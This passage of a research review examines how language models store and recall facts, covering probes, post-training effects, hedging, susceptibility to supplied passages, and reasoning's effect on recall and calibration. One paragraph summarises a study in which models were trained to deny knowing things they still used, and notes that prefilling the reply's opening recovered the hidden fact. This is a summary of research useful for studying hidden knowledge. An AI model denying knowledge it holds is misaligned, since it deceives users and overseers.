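This doesn't overturn the results of *Inside-Out*. K depends only on how the answers are ranked, so a misplaced cut-off can't lower it, and the comparison already included P(True). Villuri and colleagues also supplied the premises in the prompt, so they weren't testing recall from the weights. But the finding about plausibility still applies. The most useful addition would be a test on facts from after the model's training, where the probe in *LUMOS* still gave correct answers high scores.

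The 40% figure overstates the practical gain. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among the candidates. The safest reading is that these models can recognise many answers they rarely or never produce, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

### What post-training changes

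Post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant, can lower a fact's scores by changing how the model replies. Suppose a model declines to answer 60% of the time and gives the correct answer, "Ljubljana", 36% of the time (invented figures). Its answer probability is 0.36 across all replies, but 0.36/0.40, or 0.90, across those that attempt an answer. Reporting both numbers separates caution from storage. Hedging also lowers scores in a conflict test, where Claude 3.5's many "uncertain" answers made it look easy to persuade.

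*Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) cites earlier work in which instruction tuning mostly changed the probabilities of stylistic words, while the factual content came from the untuned model. This is only a general tendency, since further training can add or damage facts. In a more extreme case, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to deny knowing things that they still used in their replies. The most effective way to recover the secret was to write the beginning of the reply and let the model continue, which is also an easy way to check for facts hidden by a habit of refusing.

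Not every distortion comes from post-training. Villuri and colleagues found the bias towards "yes" in the untuned version of the 0.6-billion-parameter model as well.

Tuning increases resistance in some studies and reduces it in others. Kim and colleagues' tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo gave way to passages far more often than the untuned ones. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) reports that, in three model families, tuned models rejected a brief false statement much more often than untuned ones, but the difference nearly vanished when the same claim appeared in a coherent passage. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that untuned models were generally at least as easy to sway as tuned ones, except for Qwen3-8B, whose tuned version agreed with the prompt 18.1% more.

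Changes in storage are an unlikely explanation, because a fact stored more securely should also resist a coherent passage better. A simpler explanation is that the tuning data give models little practice in using documents. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few examples in three instruction-tuning datasets depended on text supplied in the prompt. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) proposes adding relevant documents to the training examples so that models rely less on their weights.

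### Reasoning before the answer

Step-by-step reasoning can bring out facts that a direct question misses. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can each answer with reasoning on or off using the same weights. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured the share of questions with at least one correct answer. Reasoning raised this share for every model on both question sets, and nearly doubled it in some cases. Most of the questions asked for a single fact, and those that needed several steps didn't benefit noticeably more.

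Part of the gain came from extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. A single copy of the sentence helped less. The content of the reasoning also mattered. The researchers extracted the related facts the model had mentioned and deleted statements that gave away the answer. Giving the remaining facts to the model with reasoning switched off recovered most of the gain. But reasoning that contained false facts was more likely to end in a wrong answer.

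Calderon and colleagues found that, in models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and only 5–20% of those it hadn't encoded. Reasoning also narrowed GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2. Most of the gain therefore more likely comes from recalling facts than from working them out, but a right answer after reasoning doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact. Default reasoning may also miss some stored facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models don't reason as well as they can on recall questions unless prompted to, and that reinforcement learning can improve this.

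Reasoning can also raise confidence without improving the answer. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models to judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health, and found that longer reasoning made the models more overconfident. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar effect in small models on problems designed to mislead them. However, *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that six reasoning models were better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 comparisons across six datasets.

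These results are compatible, because some reasoning can help a model even if longer reasoning makes it overconfident. None of the three studies isolates the recall of single facts. A researcher could repeat the control with invented subjects to find out whether reasoning has strengthened a guess or recovered a fact. If reasoning raises the model's confidence about Sandro Vitelli as much as about Marcello Bertolini, the increase does not come from what the model has stored about Bertolini.
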